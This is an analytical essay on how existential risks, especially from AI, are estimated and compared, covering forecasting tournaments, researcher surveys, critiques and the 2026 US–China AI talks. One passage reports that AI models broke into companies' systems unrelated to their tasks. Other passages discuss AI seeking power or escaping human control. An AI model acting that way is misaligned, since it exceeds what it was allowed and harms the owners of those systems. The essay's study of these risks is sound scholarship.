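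Ord warned readers that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary published soon after his book, called this surprisingly confident and suggested that the error might be a factor of ten or more for some hazards. A reader replied that a factor of three is what rounding to the nearest power of ten allows, since the halfway point between 1 and 10 on a logarithmic scale is √10, or about 3.2. This may explain the factor of three, but it doesn't show that the power of ten is right. The commentary also described it as unclear whether "unaligned AI" includes obedient systems controlled by a tyrant, or systems that make catastrophic mistakes while trying to help.

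Ord reviewed the four main risks in *The Precipice Revisited* in February 2024. He thought climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions were well below the worst scenario and partly because scientists had narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. The narrower range changed the estimate but not the danger itself, since the climate's actual sensitivity was the same as before. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms-control treaty between Russia and the United States, and the loss of a donor that had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear risk. For pandemics and AI, he found changes in both directions. He gave no new numbers because none of the risks had moved far compared with the rounding in his table, which is so coarse that a risk could double without its figure changing.

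### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was based on the idea that a large group with reasons to think hard might provide better evidence than one person's judgement. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events up to about two years ahead.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers paid them for accurate forecasts on questions that would be settled early and for arguments that persuaded others. They could not pay people for being right about extinction, so for distant questions they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers.

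A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. In the AI and nuclear rows, the experts are specialists in that row's subject.

| Cause | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
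| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction.

Four months of argument barely narrowed the gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Those who rated the risk from AI as high also tended to do so for engineered diseases and nuclear war, which suggests that their estimates partly reflect a general sense of how dangerous the world is.

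Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions instead of concentrating on the main disagreements. He also met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation: people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

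Disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming explains only part of the gap. When the organisers later asked superforecasters to assume human-level AI by 2070, their median estimate for extinction rose to 1 per cent, well below the experts' 3 per cent. A Forecasting Research Institute follow-up brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, more than 150 times the sceptics' 0.12 per cent.

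### Who was right about the near future?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four AI results, including this one, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

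This is evidence in favour of the experts on AI, but weaker evidence than four separate successes would be, because all four results came from one surge in language models. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend.

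Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk, so the results give no reason to prefer 3 per cent to 0.38 per cent. Predicting a benchmark score is a different skill from predicting whether people can control a superintelligence, and someone who misjudged how fast AI would advance could still be right about its danger.

### How wording changed the answers

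In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They gave each of three random groups a different version of a question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing it | 5% | 16.2% |
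| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the third probability can't be higher than the first. Yet its median was twice as high and its mean was three percentage points higher, a difference that chance would seldom produce in samples of this size. Describing how a disaster might happen seems to make it feel more likely. A minority gave very high figures, which pulled the means well above the medians. The same answers can therefore be accurately summarised as "AI researchers say 5 per cent", using the median, or "AI researchers say 16 per cent", using the mean.

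The wording of the questions affected the predicted dates even more. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. Asking for the year by which the probability would reach a given level, instead of the probability by a given year, cut the expected wait for machines that can do every task from 34 years to 17.

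The survey also asked about the intelligence explosion. The median respondent gave roughly even odds to the argument that, once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. That answer had not changed since 2016. But the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance of such a speed-up within two years of human-level AI.

These researchers' own forecasts can now be checked against events. They expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, but it took less than three.

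### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The tournament and the survey both took place before most of the progress described in earlier sections. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute now runs to track opinions as AI develops. The panel has over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the round held in May and June 2026. The panel considered a slow future, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The table shows the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity.

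| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with about 30 per cent if it is slow. These forecasts are conditional, so the 10 per cent figure for rapid progress is not the experts' overall estimate. Someone who gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance, and treated slow progress as the only alternative, would get an overall estimate of 4 per cent. Superforecasters gave a 70 per cent chance, and experts 62 per cent, to a much smaller disaster in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters' low 2022 forecasts for extinction therefore do not necessarily mean that they consider AI harmless.

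Even professionals can misreport such answers. In one early round, the institute presented some results as the probability that a scenario would happen, when the question had asked panellists to predict how other people would judge the scenario. A reader pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected its report and the forum post *Introducing LEAP*.

Another recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives much higher probabilities, but for outcomes that can be much less severe. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or, according to MIT's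 *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. These results don't contradict a panel that puts the chance of 10 per cent of humanity dying, more than 800 million people, at 1 per cent or less for the same year.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether it rained. Nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast of human extinction, and survival provides almost no evidence about which forecast was better. If someone in 2022 gave equal credence to the experts' 3 per cent estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, humanity's survival to 2100 should lower their credence in the experts' estimate only from 50 per cent to 49.3 per cent. The change is small because the experts' estimate implies a 97 per cent chance of survival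 and the superforecasters' implies 99.62 per cent.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes slow feedback as a basic obstacle to using forecasting tournaments for existential risks. Reciprocal scoring is one way around this obstacle. The method rewards effort, but it also rewards agreement with skilled forecasters, so if they all share a mistake, a forecaster is paid for repeating it.

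People also find very small probabilities hard to express. In a survey of college graduates linked to the tournament, the typical estimate of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when the form listed examples of unlikely events and their odds. A staff member at the institute, replying to readers, thought this would affect experts and superforecasters less because they have more practice with probabilities or had already formed a view. That is plausible, but even a thousandth of the effect would be large compared with the differences people argue about.

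Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses physics experiments, that a tiny risk estimate also has to allow for mistakes in the reasoning behind it. Suppose a careful argument gives a risk of 1 in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1 per cent if it were. The total risk is then about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the possible flaw. For asteroids, the crater record limits how high the risk could be even if the argument were flawed. AI has no such record, so a figure as low as 1 in a million is difficult to justify.

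### Who answers

About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as a major danger. Half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. Experts willing to spend months forecasting existential risks are probably more worried about them than experts who decline.

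The effect can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of people who came to a discussion at Harvard to a question close to the first one in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent, while the researchers' median was 5 per cent.

The researchers also selected themselves, since only 15 per cent of those invited took part. About 58 per cent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. If nobody who ignored the invitation would have given that answer, the true share among everyone invited would be about 9 per cent. That is a worst case, and the response rate is normal for a survey of this size, but the 58 per cent figure could still be quite inaccurate.

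Choosing people who know the subject does not solve the problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and in the 2023 survey those who had thought more about the risks gave higher numbers. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worried or whether people who are already worried go and learn the arguments.

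### Are the published numbers too high?

Thorstad, the critic of the singularity hypothesis, argues in a series of essays called *Exaggerating the Risks* that leading estimates are much higher than their evidence supports. On climate change, he points out that Ord examines the ways warming might end humanity, finds none convincing, and still puts the risk at 1 in 1,000. On AI, he objects that Carlsmith's report contains little argument for one of its most important claims, that a wide range of systems would seek power over people. On engineered pandemics, he finds the case for an estimate of 1 in 30 weak. He also thinks concern shifts towards the risks that are hardest to examine as closer study makes the others look smaller.

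A statistical effect could produce such exaggeration without any dishonesty. Suppose a risk is really 1 in 10,000 and ten people independently estimate it, each with an equal chance of being ten times too high or ten times too low. There is about a 99.9% chance that the highest estimate will be 1 in 1,000. If the highest estimate attracts the readers and the research money, the public will hear a number ten times too high.

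Thorstad's case is strongest on climate change, where there is a great deal of physical evidence and Ord has since moved towards his view. The superforecasters would support him on engineered diseases, since their median for extinction was 0.01 per cent, about 300 times lower than Ord's figure for existential catastrophe. But they also gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of the Olympiad result it went on to achieve, so sceptical forecasts have been wrong too. Thorstad's objections show that nobody has established a 10 per cent risk from AI, but they don't establish that the risk is much lower.

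### Is it better to give no number?

Some critics conclude that people should stop publishing these figures because they look more precise than they are and later forecasters copy them. The tournament's briefing material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5 per cent.

The usual reply is that anyone who has to make a decision relies on a probability, whether or not they write it down. For example, a safety measure might cost $1 billion and cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth. If the catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of world output, the measure is worth its cost when the chance of the catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000. A government that rejects the measure because the risk is "too speculative to quantify" is acting as though the chance were lower than that.

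The reply is right that silence does not mean zero, but it proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Refusing the measure implies only an upper limit on the probability, and the government may doubt that the measure would work. A person can also believe the probability lies within a range. Anything from the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent to Ord's 10 per cent is far above 1 in 10,000, so it doesn't matter for this measure which of them is right. If the measure cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 1 per cent, and the government would have to decide which of them to believe.

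## Does it help to treat these risks as one class?

Someone dividing a fixed budget between AI safety and pandemic preparedness needs to compare the two dangers, which makes sense only if they belong on one scale. Researchers who study existential risk think they do, because the worst outcomes share important features. Critics answer that the grouping depends on disputed values and leaves out many of the ways disasters happen.

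### What the risks have in common

People usually make a dangerous technology safer by trial and error. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers fix it. Bostrom argued in 2002 that nobody can manage existential risks this way, because humanity would not recover from the first failure.

The damage would also be worldwide, which gives each country a reason to leave prevention to others. Suppose a country with 4 per cent of the world's people could spend $1 billion to prevent $10 billion of expected damage, spread evenly across the world. Its share of the benefit would be $400 million, less than it spent. Companies have even less reason to pay, and future generations can't pay or vote.

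Only the worst outcomes of a hazard have these features. Most wars and pandemics leave survivors who can learn from them, and governments have had decades to respond to climate change. The class therefore contains only the most extreme outcomes of each hazard, for which there is the least evidence.

Putting the risks on one scale helps people compare what their money could achieve. On Ord's odds, halving the risk from asteroids and comets would remove a 1 in 2 million chance of existential catastrophe. Cutting the risk from AI by a hundredth would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is 2,000 times as much. But astronomers can show that a new telescope finds asteroids, while nobody can yet show that a given AI safety project reduces the risk at all.

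Some defences work against several hazards. Laboratories that test waste water for new viruses could detect both natural and engineered pandemics. Food reserves and foods produced without sunlight would help after a large asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption or a nuclear war, because any of these could darken the sky. A planner who considered those three hazards separately might reject a food reserve because none of them justified the cost alone.

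Superintelligence fits this argument least well. Grain stores would help if a limited AI system shut down power grids, but they probably wouldn't help against a system that could outplan the people guarding the grain. The defences people propose against such a system, such as better tests of its goals, wouldn't protect anyone from asteroids or volcanoes.

### Whose values define the class?

The best-known criticism came from inside the field. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the field's founding definitions depend on three contested beliefs. Transhumanism holds that moving beyond present human nature has value. Total utilitarianism holds that the best world is the one with the most total well-being, so adding happy people makes a world better. Strong longtermism holds that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far future.

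These beliefs greatly affect the value of preventing extinction. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future even if humanity never leaves Earth. If all those lives count, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10 billion lives on average. If only the roughly 8 billion people alive today count, it is worth about 8,000.

The choice can also change which risk gets priority. Someone who accepted the superforecasters' 2022 estimates could put nuclear war first if they mainly wanted to prevent deaths among people alive today, but AI first if they mainly valued the far future.

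Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would accept Bostrom's definition, which puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. CAPAS, a centre for apocalyptic studies at Heidelberg University, notes that the definition refers to threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which might one day mean machines. If humanity's robots replaced it, as Moravec hoped, that would then not necessarily count as a catastrophe.

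Ord leaves humanity's "potential" undefined. He proposes that people first make the world safe and then take time to decide together what they want from the future. Cremer and Kemp object that people can't identify threats to their potential before they know what it is. They accept that almost every moral view condemns extinction, and they recommend studying extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are best.

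That separation is sensible, and the World Economic Forum, the United Nations and RAND already make it in their lists. Defenders of the field also reply that other research communities serve other values, so one small community may specialise in the long term. This argument defends the research well, but it is weaker when the researchers recommend policies that would bind everyone.

Cremer and Kemp also think the field's values influence the remedies it proposes. Ord ranks AI as the greatest risk but recommends research on making it safe, not stopping it. Cremer and Kemp suspect that writers who hope for a technological utopia rule out bans too quickly, and point to a 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. The example shows that states can give up a technology, but weather modification was never as useful or profitable as AI,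 so it is weak evidence about whether a ban on advanced AI would hold.

In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published a broader criticism in the journal *First Monday*. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they treat as one bundle: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace this bundle to twentieth-century eugenics, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They argue that the promise of utopia and the warning of extinction come from the same ideology, and that both have encouraged people to build general-purpose AI, an effort they say exploits workers and concentrates power.

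The history supports part of this account, since Extropians and transhumanists did found much of the field. But the origin of a belief doesn't show whether it is true. Good's argument about machines that design machines doesn't depend on any view about human enhancement, and Hinton and Bengio came to their concern through work on neural networks. The bundle also includes both people who want to speed AI up and people who want to stop it.

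These objections don't refute Gebru and Torres's engineering argument. They say that people can properly test a system built for a defined purpose but not one meant to do everything, so they recommend building narrower systems. Somebody who fears superintelligence could accept that advice without accepting any of their claims about eugenics.

### What a list of hazards leaves out

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper first published in 2018, share the field's aim but object to its focus on spectacular events. They adapt a formula from disaster research:

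risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of harm, the vulnerability is a weakness in the society it strikes, and the exposure is the contact between the two. In an earthquake, weak buildings are a vulnerability and building them near a fault is exposure. If engineers halve the share of buildings that would collapse, they halve the risk without affecting earthquakes.

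Vulnerabilities have different origins, which affects what governments can do about them. Some are permanent, such as people's need for food and air. Others come from omission, such as the lack of a warning system for supervolcanoes, or from negligence, such as dependence on a few staple crops that a single disease could ruin. Some are deliberate, as when a state keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. It may do this because it thinks the policy strengthens deterrence, even though it makes an accidental war more likely.

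Several ordinary weaknesses could together cause a slow collapse in which no single event would count as an existential hazard. Liu and colleagues call this a "boring apocalypse". They add that an easy technical fix for one hazard can give politicians an excuse to avoid harder reforms.

AI surveillance is one of their examples of how a technology can affect several risks at once. It might catch someone engineering a pandemic, help a dictator find opponents, and reveal where nuclear weapons are hidden. A state that feared losing those weapons in a surprise attack might then be quicker to use them.

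The formula can guide thinking but can't be used for calculation, since nobody has units for a society's vulnerability. Liu and colleagues accept that it adds little when a hazard is so large that no preparation would help. It is also less useful against an intelligent opponent. If a society repairs five of ten equally dangerous weaknesses, a random accident does harm half as often, but a superintelligence looking for a way in could use one of the remaining five.

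Cremer and Kemp agree with the emphasis on vulnerability, and warn that a field searching for the single hazard that kills everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They would ask how much each process adds to the overall chance of extinction, rather than whether it is an existential risk by itself. Their question is more useful for climate change, which could weaken a society long before it directly threatened extinction. It makes less difference for superintelligence, because the main argument for that risk already involves a direct route to extinction.

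### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already does harm. The editors found such talk unconstructive, but *Big bang, low bar* disputes that view. If the editors were right, adding AI to lists of existential risks could be harmful.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives reduce people's concern about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in all: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

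One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation), and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics. Everyone then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

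The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1 to 5 | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
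| Impact of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the last three rows should show clear falls. The only fall, −0.42 in Study 2, narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The essay *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* takes this as evidence that worries about AI tend to add to one another, and the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 fits that view.

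The experiments do not settle the argument about institutions. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They were balanced by sex and politics but were not a random sample of the public. They gave their ratings after reading a few headlines once, whereas real coverage continues for years. More importantly, a person can worry about two things at once, but newspapers have limited space for prominent stories and parliaments have limited time.

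Research money is limited too. According to Cremer and Kemp, Open Philanthropy had by December 2021 granted $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for preventing pandemics and other biological threats, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. These figures don't show where the money would have gone if nobody had worried about superintelligence.

Warnings of extinction may also fail to persuade people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), and argue that concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners for AI regulation may therefore be more persuasive if they talk about present harms, even if talk of extinction does not distract from those harms.

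### How the risks act on one another

An AI race could cause a war between great powers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes the danger that a leading power attacks while it is still ahead because it expects a rival to overtake it. A power that is falling behind has a similar reason to attack before the gap becomes too large.

A fixed lead in time matters more under hyperbolic growth than under exponential growth. Suppose two countries' AI follows the same exponential path, doubling in capability every year, with one country three months behind. The leader's AI is always about 1.2 times as capable as the follower's. If both instead follow the same hyperbolic path, on which the leader would reach infinity after 24 months and the follower after 27, the leader's AI is 1.1 times as capable at the start, 1.5 times after 18 months, twice after 21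 months and four times after 23. A government that expects hyperbolic growth can therefore see even a three-month gap as permanent defeat.

That makes it tempting to attack the rival's project first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any rival that tried to gain AI dominance, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They hope the threat would deter anyone from trying, much as nuclear weapons deter attack.

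The temptation to strike depends on what a government believes. Suppose it rates the harm from permanent defeat at 100 and the expected harm from retaliation at 20, and that a strike would halve the rival's chance of winning. If the government thinks that chance is 30 per cent, the expected harm is 30 from waiting and 35 from striking, so it waits. At 50 per cent, the expected harm is 50 from waiting and 45 from striking, so it strikes. It will strike if it puts the chance above 40 per cent, whether or not an intelligence explosion is really possible.

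A nuclear-armed rival could retaliate with much more damage than a value of 20 represents, so real governments may be far more cautious. On the other hand, deterrence works badly when neither side can see what the other is doing, and inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell how close a company is to automated research.

The links between AI and climate change are less dramatic. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and that their use would more than double by 2030. It also estimated that wide adoption of existing AI tools in industry, transport and buildings could cut emissions in 2035 by several times what data centres would emit that year. The electricity use is much more certain than the emissions cuts, which depend on millions of people adopting the tools. If AI makes travel or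 manufacturing cheaper, people may also do more of both.

Very fast growth would create a different climate problem, because all the energy people use eventually becomes heat. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the Earth receives from the sun, the planet would warm by tens of degrees even without greenhouse gas emissions. Energy production would have to grow about 5,000-fold to reach that level, which would take almost 290 years at 3 per cent growth a year but just over twelve if production doubled every year. Such rapid growth is only a remote possibility, but the example shows how faster growth can bring a distant danger within a single generation.

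Climate change could in turn make AI harder to govern. After a drought and heatwave in 2010, Russia banned grain exports and world wheat prices jumped. Governments that face repeated shortages may trust one another less and have little time for AI treaties. Climate change could also make cooperation easier, since shared danger sometimes brings rivals together. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

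Some remedies also create new links between risks. A fleet of aircraft could cool the Earth by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Cremer and Kemp point out that if a war or another disaster then grounded the fleet for a long time, the warming it had been offsetting would return very quickly, and the survivors would face two catastrophes at once.

### One driver or many pressures?

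MacAskill and Moorhouse think that an intelligence explosion would produce many other dangers, even if AI remained under human control. They ask readers to imagine a century of technological progress in ten years, as Solomonoff once imagined it in one year. At that speed, the Manhattan Project would have taken three months from its launch to the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

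*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the resulting problems "grand challenges". They include new bioweapons, swarms of insect-sized drones, much larger nuclear arsenals, and armies of robots that would let a dictator rule without human soldiers. Less familiar ones include who owns resources in space and whether digital minds have rights. Better technology would bring better defences, and a superintelligence could help with some of the decisions. But people would have to make some decisions before that help was available, and they would still need time to understand the advice.

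A burst of very fast progress is enough for the argument to hold, provided that dangerous technologies speed up more than institutions do. If slow experiments and factories also delayed weapons, governments would have more time than the thought experiment suggests.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh takes a similarly broad view of the danger without assuming an intelligence explosion. Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* AI risk, in which a very powerful system causes a sudden catastrophe, from *accumulative* risk. Here, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks, job losses and declining trust gradually weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. On this view, someone who works on misinformation today may also be reducing an existential risk, so the choice between addressing present harms and preventing extinction is partly a false one.

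Research on "polycrisis" starts from the whole world system instead of from AI. Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues define a global polycrisis as crises in several global systems that become causally entangled and together make humanity's prospects much worse. Slow stresses such as warming or inequality leave a system fragile, and a sudden trigger pushes it into crisis. Crises can spread because systems share a stress, because one failure causes the next, or because two failures keep making each other worse. After 2020, for example, the pandemic disrupted supply chains and raised food and energy prices, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine then raised them further.

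Critics regard "polycrisis" as a new word for ordinary history, in which events have always affected one another. The concept is useful only when researchers specify which links they expect and how strong those links are. Accumulative AI risk has the same weakness, because almost any harm could contribute to a collapse, and nobody knows how much harm would cause one.

The three approaches recommend different priorities. If AI is about to make research ten times as fast, it could overwhelm every other pressure, so governments should prepare before that happens. If AI is one of many slow pressures, protecting elections, power grids and food supplies will do more good. The warning signs differ too. Accumulative risk should show up over years in measures such as public trust or the number of serious cyberattacks, whereas a decisive catastrophe might follow a period when those measures looked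 good.

An intelligence explosion would also complicate any list of separate risks. If AI helped someone design a deadly virus, an analyst could count the result under AI, under pandemics or under both. Counting it twice would exaggerate the total, and counting it only under pandemics would hide that AI had made it more likely.

### The US–China talks of 2026

Diplomats already deal with the link between AI and geopolitical conflict. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. After the May summit in Beijing, specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considered the new channels for consultation promising but uncertain.

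At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese one uses "AI", so the American wording is not evidence that the talks were about superintelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that the two sides would speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

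The incident channel could be useful. During the summer, AI models broke into the systems of companies that had nothing to do with the models' tasks. If an American model got into a Chinese military network in the same way, officers there might take it for a deliberate attack. Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened, although Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it.

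The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he gives two versions of it. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which would not rule out smaller autonomous attacks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding.

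The understanding is broader than the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it doesn't define human involvement, so an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets could count as involved despite having little control.

The governments announced no limit on developing more powerful AI and no means of inspecting each other's projects. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI kept under human control. Three days before the leaders met, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead.

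The talks therefore addressed how an AI incident or an automated weapon might start a war, but not the race itself. This may be a realistic first step, since a government can accept a hotline without giving up any advantage. But it would do little about loss of control inside a company, or about a government that thought its rival was months away from a decisive lead.

### When to use a list and when to use a map

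A ranked list is useful for dividing resources among programmes that mostly work separately. A foundation can use one to choose among asteroid surveys, vaccine research and AI safety, and a government can check that every serious hazard has a department responsible for it. All the entries must refer to the same outcome and the same period. For spending decisions, the ranking should also compare how much risk the next million dollars would remove, because the largest risk isn't always the one that money can reduce most.

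A map of interactions is more useful when action on one risk would change another, as with cooling the atmosphere or preparing for a crisis that involves several ministries. It also helps planners find defences that work against several risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes a related distinction between describing a risk by its general attributes, which helps people find widely applicable safeguards, and tracing the steps to a particular harm, which helps them see where to interrupt those steps. The two methods complement each other.

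People can also combine a list with a map. *What could go wrong?* describes a United Nations report that selects hazards by their potential to escalate when combined with certain vulnerabilities and exposures. A moderate hazard that could trigger several others may then deserve to rank above a larger one that would stay contained.

Maps of the links between risks quickly become unmanageable. The World Economic Forum's 33 risks have 1,056 possible one-way links, and good evidence supports only a few. A small map drawn for a single decision is usually more practical.

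American chip controls, for example, probably slow Chinese AI, which may reduce the danger from Chinese models and give American companies more time for safety work. But they also encourage China to build its own chips, and may make its leaders more afraid of falling permanently behind and less willing to share information after an incident. The controls could raise or lower the overall risk, depending on how strong these effects are. Officials deciding whether to tighten them need estimates of these effects much more than they need to know where AI ranks among existential risks.
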